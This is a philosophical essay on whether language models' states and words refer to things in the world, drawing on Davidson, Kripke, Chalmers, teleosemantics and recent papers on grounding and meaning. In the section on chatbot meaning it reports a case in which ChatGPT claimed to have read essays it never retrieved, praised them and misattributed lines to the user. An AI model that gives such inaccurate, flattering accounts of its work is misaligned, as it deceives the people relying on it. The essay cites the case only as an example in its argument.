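Some philosophers think relational grounding is enough. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill that words such as "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" have no clear referent and get their meaning from their relations to other concepts. Text is a good source for learning those relations. The proposal is less convincing for a word like "dog". Ned Block, who developed the underlying theory of meaning, included perception and action in a concept's role, and a text-only model has neither in any ordinary sense.

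### Tracking the truth and tracking the text

To say what gives an inner state reference, Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on teleosemantics. Their final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions:

1. The state stands in suitable causal relations to a thing in the world, so that it carries information about it.
2. The state has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

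The causal chain from dogs to the model's weights is supposed to satisfy the first condition. The second condition makes error possible, as it did for the brain's edge detector, which misrepresents a shadow as an edge when the shadow sets it off.

The same idea offers an answer to the question about the word and the animal. We can ask whether training selected the model's states for tracking text or for tracking what the text is about. During pretraining, text seems to win. Suppose that 60% of the relevant sentences in the training text say that bats are blind and 40% say that they can see. Bats can see. A model that gives the two continuations probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of

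−(0.6 × log 0.6 + 0.4 × log 0.4) ≈ 0.67

Training a model to predict text rewards it for matching what people wrote, even where they were wrong. Suppose 60% of the texts that complete a certain sentence give the same false continuation and 40% give the true one. A model that gave the true continuation a probability of 0.99 and the false one 0.01 would have an average loss of about 2.77 nats, while a model that gave them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 would have a loss of about 0.67.

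Preference tuning adds a different standard. When developers ask judges to prefer accurate answers, a state that helps the model say that bats can see becomes more likely to persist, and the accuracy of that answer depends on facts about bats. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider this the clearest route to reference. They add that helpfulness also depends on the world, because advice about a leaking pipe helps only if the leak stops. The state can have this function even if the model is sometimes wrong, just as a heart can have the function of pumping blood even if it beats imperfectly.

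But judges reward the answers they believe are correct, and one who thinks bats are blind will mark down the right answer, so training might select for what judges will accept. Where judges are well informed, accurate answers are also the ones they accept, and we may not be able to tell from the training history alone whether the state has the function of being accurate or of satisfying judges. A defender could say that the developers asked for accuracy and that the judges' mistakes are failures of the process, but this makes the function depend partly on what the developers intended.

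Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the blog post, also worried that this account would make representation too easy to achieve. Engineers tune the controller of a heating system until its internal states guide it successfully, so even a device that simple would have representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept much of this, because they say explicitly that a system can have states with content without having a mind or understanding language. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain from reference if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that it lets us say when an inner state is wrong about the world, which is useful even if the system has no beliefs.

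The theory has the odd implication that a text-only model could represent dogs when Swampman, a perfect copy of a human being, could not. Training can give the model's states functions, but Swampman's states have none on the day he forms. A stricter teleosemanticist such as Neander might deny that the model could represent dogs, because it has no evolved abilities for learning to build on.

### Reference from prediction alone

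Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining can sometimes be enough. The same situation can be described in many ways. If a story has a dog chasing a cat up a tree, later sentences may mention the barking, the branches or the owner's attempts to get the cat down. Memorising every possible wording would take a lot of capacity. A network that kept track of which animal was where could predict many wordings with less capacity, so training to predict text may favour states that track what the text describes.

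The best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. It received only lists of moves, with nothing about the board or the rules. A probe, a simple program trained to find information in a network's activity, could identify which squares were empty and which player held each of the others. Neel Nanda and colleagues then altered the activity so that a piece belonging to one player registered as belonging to the other. The model's predictions changed to moves that would have been legal on the altered board. The model was evidently using this information, which a probe alone can't show.

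Othello is an unusually favourable case, however, because the list of moves completely determines the position on the board. No amount of writing about dogs completely determines what dogs are like, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect reference from pretraining only in limited domains. As Millière and Buckner note, later work on Othello-GPT found a "bag of heuristics", many local and sometimes conflicting rules, rather than one consistent method for working out the board. A state in a network that uses such heuristics could still represent a square, but the heuristics are weaker evidence that prediction leads a network to the structure behind its data.

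### Thinking without senses

Critics often argue that language models don't think because genuine thought requires the capacity to sense, which the models lack. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding* (2024), the philosopher of mind Chalmers rejects the premise that thought requires this capacity.

Chalmers imagines a pure thinker, a being that has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images. It might judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes. This seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless something defeats the inference. Scientists might defeat it by discovering that all human thinking depends on sensory representations, but he thinks the evidence suggests that abstract concepts such as *two* don't depend on them. Externalism might also rule out pure thinkers, and Chalmers accepts that having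 the concept *water* may require a connection to water. But he sees nothing in Putnam's or Burge's arguments to show that the same is true of *two* and *plus*.

This doesn't quite answer Davidson, who could reply that a belief about numbers requires other beliefs, and that those provide the link to the environment. Chalmers would have to show that a network of beliefs about only arithmetic, logic and similar subjects could exist without any others. He makes this seem possible, which counts for something because Davidson never proved the opposite.

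Chalmers and Davidson would also disagree about an older example, which Chalmers discusses. In the eleventh century, the Persian philosopher Avicenna described a man whom God creates fully formed and floating in the air, unable to see or feel anything. Avicenna was sure the man would know that he existed. Chalmers points out that the man isn't a perfect pure thinker, since he has eyes he could use. Davidson would have a more basic objection, because a man created all at once has no past and so is in the same position as Swampman.

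According to Chalmers, a pure thinker could think about itself, about causes and laws, and about whether anything outside it was producing its thoughts. It couldn't fully grasp *red*, *loud* or *painful*, or think of something in front of it as *that*. It probably couldn't think about Barack Obama either, since nothing would connect it to him.

A language model receives and produces text, so it is not a pure thinker in this sense. Chalmers therefore adds language and imagines a thinker/talker whose only contact with the world is through words. Sentences about Obama would causally connect it to Obama through the people who wrote them. Two identical thinker/talkers, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, would even refer to different liquids by "water". The thinker/talker would still have only a partial grasp of *red*. It could use "that" for something another speaker had just mentioned, but not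 for a dog across the room.

Chalmers rejects one reason for saying that language models can't think, but he doesn't claim that they are thinker/talkers. His argument doesn't address other reasons, such as that they lack consciousness or communicative intentions. If he is right, a text-only model that did think would lack some concepts, mainly those closest to the senses.

### What the text leaves out

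Coelho Mollo and Millière review studies from 2021 to 2023 in which text-only models arranged colour words roughly as the colours themselves are related, and probes recovered the locations of cities more accurately than chance. GPT-3 could also work out directions in new text-drawn grids after seeing a few examples.

Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, made a broader comparison, between several models' ratings of about 4,442 words and existing ratings by people. One set of human ratings, from 829 people, covered qualities such as how pleasant or familiar a thing is. The other, from 3,500 people, covered how strongly we experience it through each sense and with each part of the body. The models agreed best with people on qualities that had little to do with the senses, less well on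 sensory ones and least on those involving movement. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on the visual ratings.

The order is roughly what Chalmers would predict. But these are ratings of experience, and a system could misjudge how much smell matters to people's idea of a rose while still referring to roses. People differ in this too, and someone with no sense of smell can still order roses from a florist and know which flower they want.

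In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim and colleagues (2021) found that adults born blind were less likely than sighted adults to give "yellow" as the colour of a banana. Yet both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to match in colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do. So people can learn a good deal about how colour works without seeing it, presumably much of it through conversation. The pattern is different for language models, since any current chatbot will answer that bananas are yellow.

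The research on blind people shows only that someone can understand a sensory subject without the relevant sense. It doesn't show that text alone would be enough, because a blind person has held bananas, moves around among other people and has shared objects with them since infancy, and so easily meets both of Davidson's conditions.

Other experiments test whether good predictions come from having learned the structure of a domain. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network on sequences of positions from simulated orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions very well. They then trained it further to predict the forces acting on the planets, which should have been easy if it had learned Newton's law of gravitation. Its answers implied a different law, which changed with the sample of solar systems used. The network was trained on numbers rather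 than prose, but it learned by predicting what comes next, as language models do. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that prediction can favour a compact account of the world, but a collection of shortcuts sometimes predicts well enough.

### A map with the names changed

Even if a model has learned the structure of a domain, the close match between its states and that domain doesn't establish that the states are about it, as the example of a small map shows.

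Four towns lie along a road in the order Ashby, Brook, Clay, Dene. A system has learned only which towns are next to each other. If we swap the names of Ashby and Dene, and those of Brook and Clay, each name still has the same neighbours. Everything the system has learned fits the relabelled map as well as the original, so it doesn't determine which town on the map is Ashby.

More information rules out some interpretations, but not all of them. If the gaps are 2, 5 and 9 miles, we can no longer reverse the names, because the shortest gap would be at the wrong end. But four coins on a table with gaps of 2, 5 and 9 centimetres have the same pattern. We could add that the dots stand for towns and the numbers for miles, but "town" and "mile" would be two more symbols whose meaning we had to explain. The mathematician Max Newman made a very general version of this point in 1928. If all we say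 about some things is that relations with a certain structure hold among them, any collection with the right number of members fits the description.

The usual reply is that real domains are so irregular that few wrong matches fit. Schnaus and colleagues (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, give this some support. They tried to match language models' representations of words with vision models' representations of images, without any examples of correct pairs, using only how similar the items in each set were to one another. They succeeded for many small sets of categories. But they had chosen words and images for the same categories, so the method only had to work out which word went with which image, and not which set of things the words were about.

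An ordinary map represents the road because somebody surveyed that road and because people who use the map get to Clay. The history of a language model's training text might similarly help determine what the model represents. People wrote the text because of towns, not coins, so its causes could determine which domain the structure belongs to, and the structure could then determine which state goes with which town. Neither the causes nor the structure would be enough alone. Millière and Buckner add that the system must also exploit the match, meaning that its success depends on it. For a text-only model, this returns to the example of the bats and the question of whether success means matching the world or matching what people wrote.

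The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi thinks instead that a language model has no referents outside itself and builds a coherent but closed world of its own. Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, answers her with Davidson's essay attacking the idea that different minds might organise reality in ways that nobody could translate. Davidson argued that we have no grounds for calling something a language if we can't interpret it, and that interpreting it means finding that it is largely about things we also recognise. Denson infers that if a model's sentences mean anything, they are about the same world as ours.

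This is a good answer to Fazi, but it holds only if the model represents something, which Denson deliberately leaves open. It also applies to sentences we can read, and not necessarily to the states that produce them. Coelho Mollo and Millière suspect that some of those states may track features of the world that matter for prediction but match no human concept. Davidson would deny that anything we could never interpret is a thought, but he would have less reason to deny that a network can track something we have no word for.

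## A name handed down through the training data

Suppose a language model prints "Aristotle was born in Stagira." The sentence looks true and seems to be about Aristotle. The model never met him, but neither did anyone now alive, and people still talk about him. They rely on borrowed reference, which means using a word as others use it to refer to something one has never encountered. Perhaps a model can borrow the name "Aristotle" too, whatever its inner states do or don't represent.

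### How a name reaches a speaker

The American philosopher John Searle held that a name gets its meaning from a loose cluster of descriptions. The cluster for "Aristotle" might include "the teacher of Alexander the Great" and "the most famous philosopher from Stagira". Different speakers may know different descriptions, and the name refers to whoever fits them.

Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that a speaker can refer to someone by name without knowing a description that fits only that person. Someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb still refers to Einstein, and is wrong about him. Someone who knows only that Cicero was a Roman orator still refers to Cicero, although there were many Roman orators. Samuel Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, adds the case of a person who overhears a conversation about Botticelli and thinks Botticelli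 is a kind of pasta, but can still correctly report that people were talking about Botticelli.

Kripke proposed that a name reaches us through a chain of speakers:

someone names a baby → people who know him use the name → others learn it from them → … → a speaker today uses it

To join the chain, a speaker must intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they got it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to your pet aardvark, you start a new chain. Kripke called this a picture and not a theory, and it has exceptions. The philosopher Gareth Evans gave the example of "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo mistakenly applied it to the island, presumably intending to use it as others did, and it now refers to the island.

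A model could easily be at the end of a causal chain that starts with Aristotle, but it is less clear that it can have the intention to use his name for the same person as the earlier speakers did.

### The case that a model's words refer

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways the same sentence might appear. Luke, a student, first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano when he reads in a very short article that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. He texts this to a friend. Kurt Gödel actually proved it, but Luke has still said something about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their trail wouldn't be about anyone.

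The name Luke uses refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. Suppose developers train a model on the sentence Luke read, and the model prints that sentence. Critics object that the model received only the forms of words, and that form doesn't determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that people have used these forms to refer, and that this history can determine what a word refers to even if its user, like Luke, has no access to it.

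In their view, whether a model's words refer depends on whether it belongs to a community that uses "Peano" for Peano. They take the ordinary way models converse as some evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. They think any intention speakers need must be very undemanding, perhaps a general intention to go along with the community, and they know of no clear argument for or against models having one.

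Steffen Koch, in a 2025 paper that Wheeler quotes, suggests that a model doesn't need the intention to use a name as earlier speakers did, because developers design it to apply words as its training texts apply them. This design keeps the model's use of a name in line with earlier uses, as the intention does for people. Kripke needed the intention to distinguish continuing an old use of a name from starting a new one, such as giving the name to a pet. A model that answers a question about Greek philosophy with "Aristotle" is hardly starting a new use.

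Wheeler objects that training uses the texts only as data about which words follow which, not as sentences, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books. But unlike such a count, training produces a system that puts "Aristotle" back into sentences with "Stagira" and "Alexander", and it does so because people wrote about him in those terms. Wheeler also asked ChatGPT, and its answer matched his view. That is weak support, because even an accurate description of the training wouldn't settle whether training of that kind can continue a chain of reference.

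In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) doubts that learning to predict words gives a model states with the content of thoughts. But Grindrod argues that we should use theories of language, not theories of thought, to determine whether the model's words mean anything.

In one of these theories, Evans held that a community associates each name with a body of information, some of which may be false. Producers deal directly with the named person or thing and add to the information. Consumers learn this information and use the name. Aristotle's pupils were producers, and everyone alive today is a consumer of his name. Grindrod argues that models are consumers too, because they have stored the information and can use it flexibly. Unlike people, they are never producers of any name. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in the naming practice, but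 Grindrod drops this requirement.

Grindrod also uses Millikan's account of language, on which words, like hearts, get their functions from their history. People keep reproducing a word because it helps speakers and hearers coordinate. A new use has the word's meaning if this function helps explain why the word has appeared again, even if no thought accompanies it. Grindrod thinks a language model meets this condition because training has made it sensitive to what people use words for. On Grindrod's view, a crude program that picks each word based only on the previous one does not meet it. The difference may be only one of degree, since the crude program's statistics also come from people using words for a purpose.

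In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) respond to the charge that models have no causal link to the world. They hold that being told about something is a way of being connected to it. For example, they themselves have never been to the Tianzi mountains in China but can still write about them.

A critic might reply that a person who doubts a report can go and look, while a model can only get more reports. According to Cappelen and Dever, more testimony can settle doubts about earlier testimony, and even several kinds of evidence won't satisfy a determined sceptic. This addresses whether the model's evidence is reliable, but Davidson's worry is about what makes a thought be about the mountains rather than the reports.

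Cappelen and Dever are also more confident that ChatGPT can tell them that Paris is the capital of France than they are of any theory of reference. They want such theories to explain how ChatGPT does this, and they think it is a mistake to start with a theory and then check whether ChatGPT satisfies it. But a user would have the same experience if ChatGPT had merely printed a true sentence about Paris without telling anyone anything, so the experience is better evidence that the words are about Paris than that ChatGPT is talking about Paris.

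### The missing intention

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions. They claim that models can't have these intentions, and conclude that what models print is meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it's a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would call her statement false, which suggests that her intention determines which kind of bat it is about. They extend this to all words, because any string of sounds or letters could have had a different meaning. The intention can be unconscious. It is enough that Sita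 has a concept of the animal and that this concept explains why she says "bat".

The name "Aristotle" is ambiguous too, since it was also the first name of the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, who was born in Smyrna. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, nothing determines that the model's sentence is about the philosopher.

They give several reasons for thinking that models lack even these undemanding intentions. Tokens often don't correspond to meaningful units, training only rewards the model for predicting them, and the choice of each token is partly random. They also say that the model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever meaning the word has in context.

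This last claim is true only of the model's first step, in which it looks up a fixed vector for each token. As Grindrod explains, the type of network used in current language models then replaces each vector with a weighted sum that takes account of the context. Here is a made-up example that leaves out several steps. Give each word two numbers, the first for philosophy and the second for shipping. "Aristotle" starts as (0.5, 0.5), "Stagira" as (1, 0) and "tanker" as (0, 1). If the new vector for "Aristotle" takes 60% from its old vector and 40% from an earlier word, then:

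"Aristotle" after "Stagira" = 0.6 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.4 × (1, 0) = (0.7, 0.3)

"Aristotle" after "tanker" = 0.6 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (0.3, 0.7)

A model can therefore be in a different state when it prints the philosopher's name than when it prints the magnate's. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still say that we could interpret either state in many ways, so the difference between them doesn't determine which man each is about. But defenders of borrowed reference can add that texts about the philosopher shaped one state and texts about the magnate shaped the other.

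Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language, English*, that has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If English* texts had the same statistical patterns as English texts, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and print the same strings. This is a good reason to doubt that the model is sensitive to meaning as such, but it doesn't show that the strings have no meaning. Oscar and Twin Oscar are also the same inside, yet externalists think their word "water" refers to different liquids.

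If models' sentences are meaningless, we need to explain why people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers give them an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. For example, someone who asks whether any mammals can fly will take "bat" in the answer to mean the animal, because that makes the answer relevant and probably true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has real meaning, but only because the copier preserves what Carson wrote. They think a model doesn't preserve the meanings of its training texts in this way.

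### A low bar for meaning

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, present the dispute as three claims that can't all be true:

1. What chatbots print is meaningful.
2. Words are meaningful only if their producer has communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots don't have communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the claim that chatbots' output is meaningful. Stone and Stojnić accept this claim and deny that words need an intention behind them each time they are used.

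One of their reasons is that people who criticise chatbots rely on the meaning of what chatbots print. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT praised work it had not retrieved, said it was reading "every word" and credited her with lines she hadn't written. We can call these statements false only if they mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the statements are false as readers interpret them. Stone and Stojnić worry that this sort of reply would make human meaning a matter of interpretation too, but the worry seems exaggerated, since Hattiangadi and Schoubye think human speakers' intentions settle what they mean.

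Stone and Stojnić have a better argument, from cases where a speaker's words don't match the speaker's intention. Dr. X wants a nurse to give Mary her medication at six. He looks at his watch, points at Room 9 and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He doesn't know that Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, or that his watch stopped an hour ago, at four. If the nurse gives Jane the medication at seven, the nurse has followed his instructions, although he intended something else.

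Dr. X did have an intention, however. The case shows that the meaning of words can differ from what the speaker intended, but not that words can have meaning when their producer has no intentions. Grindrod also takes an argument from the philosopher Emma Borg that people may have needed intentions to establish the conventions of a language, but it doesn't follow that everyone needs one each time they follow a convention. If this is right, a model could use "Aristotle" according to the conventions of English without intending anything.

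### What the designers intended

Wheeler agrees that the model's sentence is true, but he thinks its meaning depends on what the designers intended. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account. The bank sends automated messages to "Samuel", and each message refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank is thinking of either man. Wheeler says that the general intentions of the bank's staff, programmers and customers are enough for the messages to refer to one of them. A thermostat displays a true statement about the temperature because its makers designed it to. The developers of ChatGPT designed it to give true and relevant answers, and when it works as intended, its answers have meaning and can be true.

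Stone and Stojnić accept an explanation like this for older programs, such as those that write forecasts from weather data, because engineers decided how the words should express the data. Nobody made that decision for a chatbot, so when ChatGPT printed "those pieces" in its conversation with Guinzburg, no designer had determined that the phrase would refer to her essays. Wheeler could reply that nobody at the bank chose which Samuel to mean either. But the bank has a form on which a particular Samuel entered his name, and a chatbot has no such record connecting "Aristotle" with Aristotle.

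The designers wanted the model to write English, so their intentions may still settle what language its sentences are in, but not what each word refers to. English speakers' use of "Aristotle" could settle what the model's word "Aristotle" refers to. Wheeler instead thinks that ChatGPT treats names as descriptions, much as Searle thought everyone did. Kripke's objection then applies again. On this view, if a model's only information about Peano were the false sentence that Luke read, its word "Peano" would refer to Gödel.

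### From words to thoughts

Even if a model's words inherit their reference through the training data, that might not show anything about whether the model thinks. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether the model itself refers to Peano when its word "Peano" does. Grindrod thinks the model's words have meaning but doubts that prediction gives it mental states with content. Stone and Stojnić hold that a chatbot's sentence can mean something whether or not the chatbot has a mind. Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT has beliefs, but they infer this from what it does in conversation, such as answering questions, and not from reference alone.

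Winning this point would matter more if other people's usage also determined what a speaker thinks. Tyler Burge argued that it does. In *Knowing One's Own Mind*, Davidson retells Burge's best-known example with himself as the patient. He used to think that arthritis was inflammation of the joints caused by calcium deposits, and didn't know that gout counted as arthritis. When a doctor told him he had gout, he didn't believe he had arthritis. His belief that gout is not a form of arthritis was false.

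In another possible world, Davidson is physically the same, but other people use "arthritis" only for inflammation caused by calcium deposits. If he says "Gout is not a form of arthritis" there, he expresses a true belief about a different disease. Since Davidson himself is the same in both worlds, Burge concludes that the usage of the people around him helps determine what he believes. People can have beliefs whose content they only partly understand.

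Davidson rejected this conclusion. He argued that if other people's habits fixed his thoughts in this way, he could often be wrong about what he thinks, and he thought people normally know what they think without evidence. Burge could respond that when Davidson says "I believe that gout isn't arthritis", he uses the same word to report the belief as to express it, so his report is correct in either world. Davidson makes a similar point about people on Earth and Twin Earth, who correctly report what they believe about "water". But those people needn't misunderstand their own word, whereas the patient does, and Davidson thinks this misunderstanding changes what the patient believes.

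He illustrates this with a friend, Arthur, who knows what arthritis is. Davidson and Arthur both say that Carl has arthritis. If a third person, Smith, tells a doctor who is trying to make a diagnosis only that both men believe Carl has arthritis, the doctor may be misled. Smith would need to add that Davidson thinks arthritis must come from calcium deposits. Davidson concludes that he and Arthur had different beliefs. He admits that Burge could call Smith's simple report true but misleading, but answers that the content of one belief depends on the content of others, so we can't determine what a person believes by a simple rule about public usage.

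Davidson did think other people matter in another way, because speakers who want to be understood must give their audience the clues needed to interpret their words. He held that nobody can mean something no one else could work out, but that speakers don't have to use words as their neighbours do. So if a model's word "Aristotle" has its standard English reference, Davidson couldn't infer from that alone what the model thinks, or whether it thinks at all.

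Burge's view doesn't provide the missing step either, because it doesn't explain how borrowing content from a community could turn something into a thinker. The patient in his example already has beliefs about joints, pain and doctors, and the community's usage helps determine the content of one more belief.

### A true sentence that nobody meant

Imagine a woman who knows no English but has a phrasebook with a list of names, the words "was born in" and a list of towns. Symbols match each name to a town. A visitor points to a name, and she follows the symbols and writes "Aristotle was born in Stagira." The sentence is true, and the visitor can learn from it where Aristotle was born. If she had matched the wrong symbols and written "Athens", the sentence would have been false, but she wouldn't have been lying or mistaken about Aristotle, because she has no idea that the sentence is about a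 person.

Whoever wrote the phrasebook supplied the meaning, as the programmer did for Davidson's machine. A model could likewise print a true sentence about Aristotle without meaning anything by it.

According to the British philosopher Paul Grice, to mean something by a sentence, a speaker must intend to affect an audience's thoughts, partly by getting the audience to recognise that intention. Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have such intentions. Preference tuning rewards what judges have generally liked, not an effect on what the current user believes. It might even favour an agreeable phrase regardless of what it means in context. A system tuned this way could produce many true sentences without trying to inform anyone.

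A defender of models can reply that people depend on others for most of what they can name. Luke can't tell Peano from Gödel, and most people know nothing about Stagira except that Aristotle came from there.

But Luke already spoke English and knew what it was to prove something, so he only had to borrow a name. Cappelen and Dever themselves say that a model doesn't understand English during training, and so may not count as being told what the training texts say. The model would have to borrow the whole language at once. A child also starts without a language, but has things to look at and people to talk to. The comparison between models and people therefore works best for names like "Aristotle", which everyone now alive has borrowed, and much less well for words like "dog".

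## A model that people correct and that shares a scene with them

When a child calls a cow a dog, the cow is in front of her and an adult corrects her. Pretraining on text gives a model neither a shared object nor a person to correct it. But developers tune chatbots on people's judgements, and users argue with the chatbots every day. In 2026 the leading systems can also take in images, use software tools and work on a task for hours, and some models control robots. So a model may now have something like a partner and something like a shared object, though Davidson's argument requires both in the same exchange.

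### A judge chooses between two answers

Suppose a developer asks a model "Can my dog eat grapes?" and the model produces two answers. One recommends grapes as a healthy treat, and the other warns that they can poison dogs. A judge picks the warning, and preference tuning makes such answers more likely. This resembles an adult rewarding a child for saying "table".

However, the child and the adult have a table in front of them, while the judge has no grapes or dogs in her office. She is reacting to two pieces of text, using what she knows about dogs, and the model produced both texts from the question and its weights. The nearest common cause of the judge's and the model's responses is the typed question. The poisoned dogs that led vets to write about grapes may be a much more distant common cause, since the judge probably learned about the danger from the same vets. But nothing in the exchange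 determines that the judge and the model are both responding to the dogs rather than to the question.

The judge's reaction also reaches the model in a very thin form. In a common method, developers first train a second network to predict which answers judges will prefer. This network gives each answer a score, and the scores translate into a prediction:

probability that a judge prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

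If the warning scores 2 and the recommendation scores 1, the predicted probability that a judge will prefer the warning is about 0.73. An algorithm then changes the model's weights to make its answers score higher. People never see most of the answers the model produces at this stage.

An answer can get a low score because it is false, rude or too long, and the score alone doesn't show which. An adult correcting a child can explain the mistake: "No, that's a stool, you sit on it." Written comments from judges would give developers more information, but the model still wouldn't have the object being discussed, such as a grape, in front of it.

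The model also doesn't get its low score as an input it can think about. The algorithm uses the score to change the weights, and the model then behaves differently. Davidson would say that a child who has only been through the first rounds of rewards has likewise changed its behavior without thinking about a mistake, because he didn't think conditioning alone gives anyone the idea of being wrong. But the child goes on to have conversations about tables, whereas preference tuning continues only with more scores.

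### Do only chatbots' words refer?

Feedback might still give a model's words reference, which requires less than thought does. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts the debate into five positions and adds one of his own. He distinguishes inferential meaning, the relations among pieces of text, from reference, which connects text with the world. Someone who knows that buying a car means buying a vehicle has grasped part of the inferential meaning of "car".

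| Position | Inferential meaning | Reference | Source of reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | None |
| 2 | Yes | No | None |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | A match between the model's inner organisation and the world |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | The model's place in a chain of speakers and writers |
| 5 | Yes | Only in chatbots | Learning from people's feedback |
| Søgaard's own | Yes | Yes | Both inner organisation and outside causes |

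Søgaard suspects that defenders of the first position really hold the second. Models handle sentences they have never seen, and most are too small to memorise more than a fraction of their training text, so they must have learned something about how word meanings are related.

The fifth position is the closest to Davidson's, because it requires a responsive human being. Søgaard attributes it to Patrick Butlin, who argued in 2021 that chatbots can come to share people's concepts. Butlin's criteria include deference to experts. If a chatbot learns that experts don't count whales as fish, it must be disposed to stop treating them as fish. Søgaard replies that a model trained only on text can meet this criterion too, if we count the writers of the text as experts. He also attributes the position to Coelho Mollo and Millière, citing the 2023 version of their paper, although they allow that pretraining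 may sometimes be enough.

Søgaard's main objection is that tuning might leave a model unchanged because it was already good at dialogue. The bare model and the chatbot would then be identical, but on the fifth position only the chatbot's words would refer. Søgaard calls this absurd. An externalist is less likely to find it so, since Oscar and Twin Oscar are also identical and yet mean different things by their words. The more serious problem is that it is hard to see how feedback that changed nothing could have connected the chatbot's words with the world.

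Søgaard has an equally good objection to the view that a place in the chain is enough. Two models with different random starting weights learn from a single sentence about Benny slamming a door. One learns to expect "door" because of "slams", the other because of "Benny". Both can complete the sentence, and both have the same causal link to its writer, but only the first has learned something useful about doors. Corrections can fail in the same way. After identical feedback about grapes, one model might learn that grapes harm dogs and another that judges like warnings.

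Søgaard thinks inner organisation may settle what a colour word refers to, while a chain of speakers settles what a proper name refers to. This distinction is sensible, but it doesn't involve triangulation. He defends a weak form of reference, in which a model's representations match other representations, such as a vision model's. Davidson wanted two parties to respond to the same thing and to each other, and two sets of representations can match without either party responding to the other.

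### A dog that only one of them can see

A user types that there is a big grey dog with pointed ears in the garden. The model suggests a husky. The user objects that its eyes are yellow and its tail hangs straight down, and the model says that in that case it might be a wolf. The model has taken account of an objection, as a partner would. But the dog affects it only through the user's sentences:

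dog → the user sees it → the user types a description → the model answers

Davidson required each party to have its own causal connection to the dog. Here the model is connected to the dog only through the user, so nothing on the model's side would be different if the user had made the dog up.

A friend on the telephone would be in the same position as the model with respect to this dog. She could still think about it, because she has looked at other dogs with other people. So the exchange is adequate as a conversation, but it can't give the model the kind of history with dogs that the friend already has.

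The model can also question what the user says. If the user lives in Ireland and now insists the animal is a wolf, the model can point out that wild wolves died out there centuries ago, and the user may go back to the window and notice a collar. Each has then given the other a reason to reconsider, though only the user can look again.

Some objects are present to both the user and the model even in a text conversation. Suppose the user pastes in a short computer program and predicts that it will print 4, while the model predicts 5. The model then runs the program with a tool, and the result is 4. Both responded to the same program and to each other's written claims about it, and a result that neither controlled settled their disagreement. The user sees letters on a screen and the model receives tokens, but this is no more of an obstacle to sharing the program than one person seeing a table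 while another feels it is to sharing the table.

This seems to satisfy most of Davidson's requirements, and the shared object in his triangle can be a program as well as a table. It is still unclear whether the model takes the result as showing that it was *wrong* or merely produces the apology that usually follows such a result. Davidson could reply, as he could about mathematics, that beliefs come in networks, but that gives no reason why two parties couldn't triangulate on a piece of text.

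### Who is speaking?

In lecture slides, the linguist Schlangen (2026) asks who is speaking when a chatbot replies, and sets out two opposite answers. One is that nobody is, because the machine only manipulates strings. The other is that an artificial person is speaking, just as it seems.

Cappelen and Dever defend something close to the second answer. They start from observations about what ChatGPT does in conversation, assume that mental states come in networks, and conclude that it is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. Davidson accepted the assumption about networks but drew nearly the opposite conclusion from it. He would dispute the observations, because describing the machine as answering a question already treats it as a speaker.

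*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) avoids this dispute by drawing on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that communication is a system separate from the minds of the people involved. Their minds can disturb the system from outside but aren't part of it. On this view, a chatbot can take part in communication whether or not it has a mind, so its taking part doesn't show whether it thinks. Davidson cared about communication because he believed that taking part in it does show this.

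In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue that a language model is not an autonomous agent, because it isn't the product of its own activity, doesn't generate its own norms or goals, and isn't fully the source of its interactions. They call it an "interlocutor automaton" and compare it to a library that talks, but they still think people can have genuine conversational experiences with it.

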